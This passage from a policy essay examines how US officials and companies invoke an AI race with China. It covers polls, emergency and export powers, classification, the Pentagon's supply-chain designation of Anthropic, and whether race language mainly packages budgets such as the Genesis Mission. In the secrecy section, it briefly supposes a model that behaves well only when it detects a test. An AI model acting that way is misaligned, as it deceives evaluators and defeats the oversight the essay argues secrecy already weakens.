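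The best experiment on race language dates from June 2018, well before most people had used a chatbot. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then also read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One made the nationalist case for staying ahead, one warned that an arms race could end in catastrophe, and one appealed to common humanity.

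Participants then rated two policies, more investment in military AI and cooperation with China. The nationalist article barely changed their answers. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many people apparently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. However, the experiment tested one short article at a time, and years of speeches may have a different effect.

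Newer surveys mostly ask people to choose between speed and caution:

| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 8 in 10 prefer careful development, 2 in 10 prefer speed to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | A majority prefers stricter rules even if the AI lead might go to China |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

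The Fox question, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), makes caution easy to choose because few people will reject a "careful approach" to managing risks. The question in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) is a harder test because it includes the possibility of falling behind China.

The AP-NORC poll, which has a margin of error of 2.9 points, ended on September 28, the day before the accord. In it, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same of competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but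 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

Americans nevertheless care about the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most consider American leadership in AI crucial. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 43% considered it extremely or very important. Pew's respondents were also three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure. So a good part of the public already believes something more alarming than Trump does, yet most people still do not want to hurry.

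Weapons may be different. Gallup found in 2025 that support for American AI weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. People seem to respond to a rival's actual weapon in a way they don't respond to a general contest for leadership.

Moral support of this kind has no direct effect on an executive order, but politicians notice elections. On November 6, days after the Democrats' midterm victories, Rowe (2026) reported the cancellation in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*. The headline linked the decision to "anti-AI midterm results," though the timing alone cannot show that voters caused it.

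### Threats in a tool people use every day

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, suggests why some audiences resist. He uses "low AGI" for commercial systems that the public can use and "high AGI" for systems that states build for defense and intelligence. Drawing on a theory from social psychology, he argues that people think concretely about things they deal with directly and abstractly about distant things. A researcher who works with a model every day knows how it fails, and weighs any claim that it threatens civilization against that experience. Hardly anyone has used a secret Chinese military system, so a claim about one meets little resistance.

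Max offers no data, and his examples are researchers and European companies, not the general public. Americans' choice of apps gives him some support. RAND notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its January 2025 release, and that a third of adults report using TikTok despite repeated calls to ban it on security grounds.

But familiarity has not made Americans calm about AI itself. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use AI every month, yet they were also more likely to want a slower pace. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Age could explain this better than use does, but the pattern still suggests that daily experience weakens the claim about a foreign enemy more than worry about the technology.

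Hansen and Nissenbaum describe how experience can also make a threat more believable. In cyber security, officials and companies point to familiar troubles, such as a virus on a home computer, to make a national disaster seem plausible. Similarly, someone whose AI assistant has deleted the wrong files may find a warning about runaway AI easier to believe.

Max's argument applies most clearly inside government. When a state moves AI research behind a security perimeter, fewer people know the systems well enough to dispute officials' claims about them.

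## The powers, money and secrecy that the security claim can unlock

American law gives officials several ways to restrict AI research on security grounds, most of which do not require a declared emergency. Congress passed the older laws to deal with steel, atomic bombs and enemy assets.

| Legal route | What triggers it | Use on AI by December 2026 | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | President finds an order necessary for national defense | Safety reports in 2024, a threat against Anthropic in 2026 | Congress, through funding and renewal |
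| Emergency economic powers | President declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Limits on investment in Chinese AI | Courts |
| Export controls | Commerce Department sees a risk to security or foreign policy | Chips since 2022, one AI model in June 2026 | Congress |
| Classification and special access | An official expects disclosure to cause damage | A classified test of models' hacking ability | A few congressional committees |
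| Invention secrecy orders | A defense agency objects to a patent application | Unknown | Appeal to the Commerce Department |
| Restricted data | The subject of the information | None | Courts, largely untested |
| Supply chain exclusion | An agency head finds a supplier risky | Anthropic, in 2026 | Courts |

### Priority orders and money

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put defense orders ahead of civilian ones. The DX rating that the China commission wanted for its AGI program is one of the act's tools. A president only has to find that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defense, a term Congress has gradually redefined to include energy and critical infrastructure. A company that normally sells an item must accept a rated order for it, and the act protects the company if it breaks other contracts as a result. Other parts of the act let the government lend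 to manufacturers, commit to buying their products and demand information from them. Congress controls the money and has to renew most of the act every few years, but it does not approve individual ratings.

The Biden administration was the first to use the Defense Production Act on AI, and used it to obtain information. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes a requirement that developers of major systems report their safety tests to the government. A law for wartime mobilization was therefore first applied to AI as a form of risk management. Trump revoked the order behind the requirement on the day he returned to office.

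The act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its Claude models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). It is doubtful that the act allows this. A priority rating puts a customer's order ahead of others for something a company already sells, and a Claude without those limits may count as a different product. The Pentagon never tested the point in court.

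*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also raises doubts about whether the act provides enough authority for a single AGI program. A president could use the act to get chips and electrical equipment to such a program first. But the act doesn't clearly allow a president to merge rival companies, take over their models or reassign their researchers, so a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably need a new law or the companies' consent.

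Presidents use the Defense Production Act freely for ordinary industrial purposes. Trump turned to it in June 2026 to rebuild weapon stocks after the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that by October the administration was using the act to fund a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries. His employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to most subsidies, but the pipeline supports his point. If a gas pipeline can count as national defense, an official seeking money for a data center hardly needs to claim that the nation's survival is at stake.

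### Foreign threats and foreign buyers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires the president to declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have renewed some of these emergencies for decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto the resolution. Courts have recently been the stronger check, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not allow Trump to impose tariffs.

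The clearest use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act on AI is President Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The act would be a poor basis for a national AI program, because it deals with foreign transactions and provides no money. Senator Sanders's declaration of an AI emergency has no effect under the act, because only a president can declare an emergency under it.

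The government can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports that might harm national security or foreign policy, and Congress exempted these decisions from most of the court review that other regulations face. The department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties.

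Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers in other countries that had the chips. To close that gap, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to ship advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It makes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Exporters also need a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that they will be diverted, though American-owned buyers are largely exempt.

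The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on November 19, the day the government published it. The public then had 60 days to comment, but the rule was already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), names the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as the rule's authors.

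Commerce had already used export controls that June to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for experts considering government work, notes that the controls had previously centered on hardware. A chip maker that loses a foreign market can often sell the same chips at home, but a restriction on a model affects the AI company's main product, which may have users in dozens of countries.

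### Four kinds of secrecy

Under a 2009 executive order, trained officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and they expect its disclosure to damage national security. They therefore normally can't classify the weights of a private company's model (the numbers that store what it learned in training) while the weights are on the company's own servers. A national AI program would change this, because officials can classify work that a company does for the government. The order forbids them to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but only people with a clearance are able to notice when officials break this rule.

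Special access programs add another barrier, because even someone with a top secret clearance cannot see the work unless the program's managers put that person on a list. The Pentagon has to report on these programs to the congressional defense committees, but the defense secretary can limit reports on the most sensitive ones to a few committee leaders.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to private inventors who never took government money. The patent office shows certain applications to defense agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, usually for a year at a time. Roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. An inventor can appeal to the Commerce Department and claim compensation. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether any of the orders cover AI, because the orders' subjects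 are secret. An AI company can avoid the process by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for a patent.

The strongest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It created a category called *restricted data*, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material in them. Such information is "born secret," meaning that it is secret without any official deciding to classify it, even if a physicist with no government connection works it out. The 1946 act also gave the government a monopoly on owning fissile material.

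In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge granted an injunction, but others published similar material within months and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the state to suppress ideas that a private citizen developed independently.

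Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research born secret. That law would work less well than the nuclear law did. In 1946, most people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the American or British government, and anyone else still needed uranium or plutonium. Today, thousands of researchers in many countries know how to train a large model, and much of the method has been published. A new law could still protect recent discoveries and model weights.

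### A review that companies may refuse

The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, after postponing it in May, uses very little of this power. Like the May draft, it authorizes no mandatory licensing, and the White House says in its fact sheet that this applies to developing models as well as releasing them.

Companies may measure their models against a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) draws on it to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defenses. The Treasury Department runs a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and patch software flaws together.

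Horizon reports that the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cyber defense agency lead work on the test. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead but has only a consulting role. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. The choice of agency matters to outsiders because a civilian agency could more easily publish its methods.

A company can refuse the review. But the NSA's parent department is a large customer, and the government showed in the same month that it could restrict a model's foreign users. Even if no official ever threatens to cancel contracts or restrict users over a refusal, a company's lawyers will probably consider the risk before they advise refusing.

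### An intelligence chief in charge

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force." DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This is an unusual job for someone who oversees 18 intelligence agencies, though Clayton, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, is not a typical spy chief.

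The Super Intelligence Force is less military than its name suggests. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and the Pentagon's chief technology officer as vice chairs. The group's first report, on AI's risks and opportunities, is due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027.

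The report is also supposed to recommend how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better to security breaches. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) likewise found the group focusing on current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The group therefore has no special authority. A company that hears from it has most reason to worry about the agencies its members run, such as the trade commission, which can sue over deceptive business practices.

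The group's charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats to society and, in the same sentence, warns against overregulation. Clayton has explained that warning with the superiority rationale, saying that "the risk of not being first is high." In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown to give companies time to evaluate new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton rejected the idea. He treats AI as a national security issue, but so far he has taken that mostly as a reason for the government to hold back.

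### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The government went much further against one of its own suppliers. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which describes the later court opinion. Amodei refused on February 26.

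The Pentagon could have let its contracts with Anthropic run out and bought from a competitor. Instead, it skipped the ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used law on supply chain security, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out. Congress had passed that law in 2018 out of concern about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecom equipment. Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even for non-military work.

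Hegseth relied on two separate statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rested on a procurement law that applies only to the Pentagon, and the other on the 2018 act. The Pentagon's law concerns sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary," while the 2018 act covers the same conduct by "any person." An American company fits the second term more easily, which helps explain the results.

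In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government that summer. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim." Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

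The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 act, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict," according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

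Katsas identified a real problem, since an army cannot easily rely on software that its maker might change during a war because the maker disapproves of a mission. But his reasoning would apply to almost any supplier that has principles and updates its products, and AI companies update their models constantly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about how the act defines a supply chain risk.

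The government's lawyers described the California designation as much narrower than the original orders. They told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In September, Klare (2026) wrote in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some way.

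Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The best argument for more secrecy is the risk of theft. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but the result is a set of files. A spy who copies them gets the finished system without the years of work, and the owner cannot take it back. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, which matters if the model is dangerous.

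Gladstone AI, a small company that has advised the State Department on AI risks, made this case in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*. Gladstone's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, consulted intelligence professionals, special forces veterans, data center specialists and people from the leading labs. They concluded that American AI data centers were vulnerable to Chinese spying and that a cheap act of sabotage could disable one for months. Many critical components come from China, which could also delay deliveries in a crisis.

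According to the report, a government-backed project would have to solve this problem before it built anything. The report recommends that security specialists help design the data centers, since adding protection later is slow and expensive, and that supply chains depend less on China. It also recommends much stricter security inside the labs, including closer vetting of staff. If that vetting excluded foreign citizens, the project would be harder to spy on but worse at AI, because many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and a large share of them are Chinese.

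These measures mostly protect objects, such as weights, chips and buildings, unlike secrecy about what researchers learn from the models. Suppose a model in a national program learns to behave well only when it detects a test. If a commercial developer found this fault in its own model, it could publish the finding, and rivals could check theirs. If it kept quiet, outside researchers might still discover the problem after release, or an employee might tell a reporter.

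The managers of a special access program would decide who could examine the model, and those reviewers could not publish what they found. An employee who told a reporter about the findings could go to prison. Staff could complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but few people in those offices would know enough about machine learning to judge a disputed test. Competing labs, unaware of the program's mistakes, might repeat them.

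Secrecy also makes budgets harder to judge, since the government publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending. In April 1990, for example, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the Navy's A-12 attack plane, a special access program, was on course. Within weeks the contractors admitted that it was late and over budget. Cheney cancelled it the following January, after the government had spent billions of dollars and received no aircraft. Many open programs also overrun, but more people have a chance to notice. The problem would be worse for AGI, because it is harder to tell whether an AGI program has succeeded than whether a plane can fly.

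Some secrecy about failures is reasonable. A report on how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help others do the same, and a detailed account of an unfixed security hole helps attackers. A program could deal with much of this by giving security clearances to evaluators it does not employ and letting them publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. It could then guard its weights as closely as Gladstone AI wants without being the only judge of its own safety, though managers who are behind schedule may not welcome the review.

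The Pentagon strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 already has a classified annex, but the Anthropic dispute took place largely in public. Lin could call the government's record slim because the government had to give it to her. A contractor inside a secret program would have more trouble getting a judge to review the record.

### How exceptional the measures are

Most of the American measures on AI fall short of the Copenhagen School's standard, which requires that rules be broken or suspended. The chip controls rest on a standing law and have outlasted a change of president. The June order lets companies decline, and the Super Intelligence Force works with existing powers. The action against Anthropic is the clearest exception. Hegseth invoked a rarely used law against a domestic company over a contract dispute, and a federal judge found that the government had acted illegally under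 the other statute.

Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist and the best-known member of the Paris School, argued in *Security and Immigration* (2002) that European governments had turned migration into a security problem mainly through the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers. After the Cold War, their agencies were looking for new missions and competed over who understood the new dangers best. They built databases, compiled statistics and drew up profiles of risky travelers. No leader had to convince the public that migrants threatened the nation's survival, because the agencies had already organized their work around migration by the time politicians debated it.

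Bigo calls these people professionals of unease. In his account, they gain authority because others accept that they know about threats, often from information outsiders cannot see. A measure can therefore be legal and still put a subject under the control of security agencies.

His account fits the June review much better than the Copenhagen School's does. Trump gave an intelligence agency a test to develop and a category of covered models to fill, without suspending any rules or declaring an emergency. The agencies had already been arguing about which of them was best qualified. Once the NSA has a staff for this work and a list of covered models, other officials can use the list for their own purposes. A bank regulator might ask whether a bank's AI supplier took part in the review, or a procurement office might prefer companies that did. Companies could still decline the review, but they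 might lose business as a result.

None of that has happened yet, and the scheme could stay small. Horizon notes that the federal cyber defense agency, which helps lead the work, has lost about a third of its staff in a year, and it expects the division of labor among agencies to keep changing. One weakness of Bigo's approach is that someone who expects security to spread can see it spreading in nearly any new office. His approach would look weaker here if Commerce's civilian center took over the evaluations and published its methods, or if companies stopped submitting models and faced no consequences.

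Bigo's account also does not explain the 12 days before Trump signed well. It implies that a negotiated order would go through as a matter of routine, but a few phone calls stopped this one in a morning.

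## The case that superiority language is packaging for budgets

Most American measures on AI rest on ordinary law, so the talk of survival and dominance may simply be meant to help people get money, rather than to suspend the rules.

On the packaging reading, researchers use superiority language to win funding for work they already want to do. An engineer who wants to model the power grid, for example, competes for funding with thousands of other researchers. If she says the United States must model its grid with AI before China pulls ahead, officials and legislators pay more attention. Her colleagues notice and write their next proposals the same way. When the money comes, she models the grid much as she would have anyway.

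The argument could fail if funders don't pay more to counter threats than to support other good causes, or if the new money changes the engineer's work.

### Why talk and work can drift apart

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organization's official account of itself can differ from its daily work. Organizations need approval as well as results, so managers adopt the plans, titles and procedures that outsiders expect. Following these strictly would often interfere with the work, so managers keep the two separate, a practice Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. A school may satisfy inspectors with certified teachers and an approved curriculum while nobody looks closely at what happens in the classroom.

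The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that leaders who face conflicting demands can meet one in what they say and another in what their staff do. Forceful talk can make it easier to do little, because it partly satisfies the people who wanted action. Brunsson did not think this was always wrong. If some voters want to beat China and others want open science, this may be the only way for a government to keep both groups' support.

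*Threat inflation* means that officials or other elites stir up more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would support. Unlike decoupling, it depends on whether the threat is real, so anyone who alleges it has to estimate the danger first, a step securitization theory leaves out. Packaging can happen without inflation. Chinese competition in AI could be as serious as Energy Secretary Chris Wright believes and still have little to do with a project on the cost of housing.

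No one has to manipulate the funders, either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on "hawkish biases," systematic errors that push people toward competitive strategies. An appropriator with those biases would favor the frightening proposal in good faith.

### The memo that Acheson wanted to hit hard

In early 1950 President Truman was trying to hold military spending to about $13 billion a year. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, and a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department thought the limit was dangerous. Their report, NSC-68, described a Soviet drive for world domination and called for a rapid buildup of American and allied strength. It contained no cost estimate, though Nitze privately expected about $40 billion a year.

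Dean Acheson, who was secretary of state when NSC-68 was written, wrote in his 1969 memoir that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that Truman could make a decision and officials would carry it out. He conceded that he and his colleagues may have made their points "clearer than truth." Acheson needed to persuade the officials who could block the funding, above all Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. The public was never the audience, since the government kept NSC-68 secret until 1975.

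Truman received the report in April and asked what it would cost. North Korea invaded the South on June 25, and he adopted the report's conclusions as policy on September 30. Defense spending rose from about $14 billion in fiscal 1950 to about $53 billion in fiscal 1953, although much of the increase paid for the war. The invasion was probably more persuasive than the report, but officials already had a case for a larger military when the war began.

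### Student loans for national defense

Bills for general federal aid to education had failed for years because of disputes over federal control, segregation and religious schools. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, an argument that few colleagues wanted to oppose. Elliott had been working on aid for college students before the launch. In September 1958 their bill became the National Defense Education Act, which authorized roughly $1 billion over four years.

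The National Defense Education Act paid for low-interest student loans, graduate fellowships, school laboratory equipment, language teaching and guidance counselors. Borrowers owed the military nothing, and those who became schoolteachers could have up to half of their loans forgiven. Stewart McClure, the Senate committee aide who took credit for the act's name, later called it "a horrible title, but it worked."

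Even in this unusually clear case of packaging, the act's title affected its contents. The act favored science, mathematics and modern languages over other subjects, and it required borrowers to sign an affidavit that they did not support any organization seeking to overthrow the government. Harvard and Yale left the loan program in protest, and Congress dropped the affidavit in 1962.

The White House now presents school programs in a similar way. It opens its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* by declaring that the country is in a race and intends to win it. Further down the page, it advertises AI lessons for schoolchildren and a contest for students and teachers.

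### What the Genesis Mission does

Wright first compared AI to the Manhattan Project during a tour of the national laboratories in February 2025. At Los Alamos, he said that coming second in AI would be just as harrowing as losing the race for the bomb, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. Later that week, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he called for a "Manhattan Project 2". According to the laboratory's own news service, ORNL, he was there with Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who chaired the House subcommittee that drafts the Energy Department's budget, and Senator Bill Hagerty, also an appropriator.

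Fleischmann talked about winning the "AI Arms Race," according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), on a day when more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried out commercial AI models on their research problems. Using arms-race language for such an event fits the packaging reading very well. But Wright's department grew out of the Manhattan Project and still looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so a military comparison would have come naturally to him.

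Trump's order of November 2025 is much less warlike after its first paragraph. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate a computing platform on one of them. The priority fields include biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. The order also directed Trump's science adviser to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries, which is unusual for a program framed as a race. In seven places, it makes the work depend on whatever money Congress provides, whereas Congress funded the atomic bomb project with hardly a question.

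The best evidence that superiority language is packaging comes from *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to fund the program. It found that the 26 challenges Wright's department originally chose (there are now 33) came largely from projects already under way at its 17 laboratories. The challenge on cheaper nuclear energy, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's computer models of reactors. The Biden administration had also proposed an AI program for science and security, called FASST, which never got past planning. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project, unlike Genesis Mission, had a single goal.

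The department showed a video of the platform on July 22, 2026, about a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop (2026) reports that this came after several delays and false starts. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) counts 297 projects at 369 institutions by the first anniversary. It also lists Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the power grid in 24 hours.

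These are mostly results of organizing and spending. The program's main aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and a year is too short to tell whether scientists are discovering more.

The government has already changed its wording once without visibly changing the work. Trump's 2025 order is about artificial intelligence, but the anniversary fact sheet says it was meant to harness "Super Intelligence." The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 18 additional projects under the new name in October, nine days after Trump imposed it. Applicants must have written their proposals well before that, so the name cannot have shaped them.

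### Who is paying for it

In an interview with Wilkinson (2026) for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the program, said it was "limited by funding" and that he had no bigger priority than Congress. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (AIP, 2026) and Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) cover other parts of the budget. Some of the sums may overlap.

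| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards to build the platform | $320 million | Awarded | IFP |
| First research awards, July | Over $250 million | Awarded | AIP |
| Awards to large teams, October | $159 million | Awarded | Graham |
| Company contributions | $2.5 billion | Pledged as computing, model access and similar help | Wilkinson |
| Federal agencies' commitments | Over $5 billion | Pledged | Wilkinson |
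| Request for a new AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers | Wilkinson |
| Senate draft for Genesis work | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law | Wilkinson |

The companies' figure may be too high, because a company can value its own computing time generously. Google's share, for instance, includes $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Partners also get access to the department's data and expertise, which is a good reason to join whether or not China is ahead.

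Congress has been harder to persuade. The White House wanted to pay for the new office by moving $1.2 billion out of the Office of Science, which funds much of the country's basic physics. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the House spending bill included nothing for the new office and $8.53 billion for the Office of Science, $1.39 billion more than the White House had requested.

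Yet the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* praises Genesis and presents the bill as supporting it. The committee may have meant that the laboratories could do this work with their usual money. Even so, legislators endorsed the race in words and funded the laboratories as before, a pattern Brunsson would recognize. So the first half of the packaging argument, that threats bring in money, looks weaker in this case than the second half.

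The second half has problems too. The White House's request would have cut the department's biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million. Paying for AI by more than halving the biology budget changes what scientists do, even if none of them works on a weapon. Critics quoted in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) find such cuts hard to reconcile with the administration's research goals. Gil disputes reports that his office is already diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

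The Pentagon's involvement also counts against the view that superiority language is only packaging for budgets. At the July summit, the Pentagon said it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. NASA expected to contribute over $100 million in the next few years. IFP also lists more and better nuclear weapons among the program's goals.

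The weapons goals are the weaker evidence, because the Energy Department was responsible for nuclear weapons long before Genesis. About $33 billion of the $54 billion in its 2027 request is for the agency that maintains them. The Pentagon's money is stronger evidence, unless it pays for AI research the Pentagon was going to fund anyway.

### Companies that want fewer rules

Companies have used the same language to ask for exemptions. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google sent the White House their suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a global competition that policy decisions would settle.

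In its filing, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and argued that letting companies train models on copyrighted material was a matter of national security. Authors had been suing OpenAI over such training since 2023, in a dispute about who should be paid for books and articles. Presenting that dispute as a national security matter is a clear example of packaging.

That May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The moratorium did not become law. Abiri calls the reasoning behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country makes itself safer by giving up safety rules to go faster. This is true only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed helps national security more than the rules do.

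Abiri rejects all of these assumptions. The first fails, in Abiri's view, because the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a few months of extra speed would not produce a lasting advantage. A defender of the race would reply that the shrinking gap is why every month matters. Who is right depends on whether the race has a finish line, because a two-month lead at the right moment could decide the outcome if it does, but would have little lasting value if it doesn't.

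Companies objected to regulation before they talked so much about China. In May 2023 Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules being drafted there. Companies have since kept opposing regulation but changed their reasons, as we would expect if superiority language is packaging. Altman also supported Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that every lost month endangers the country, though he may have changed his mind after the summer's security incidents. An argument can still be true when the company making it benefits from it.

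### Promises without a due date

Besides threats, the packaging includes the promise of an enormous reward for whoever reaches AGI first. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary technology hype from *deep hype*. Ordinary hype rises quickly and often ends in disappointment when buyers try the product. Deep hype is the promise that a technology will transform civilization at some unspecified time. Nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment can continue for many years.

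AGI has no agreed definition, so its promoters can move the date or change the description without admitting defeat. A company that says it can make insulin doesn't have that option, because it fails if it doesn't make insulin. Venture capital also makes the promise of AGI easier to sustain, because investors in young companies can profit when others come to share their expectations, long before there is a finished product.

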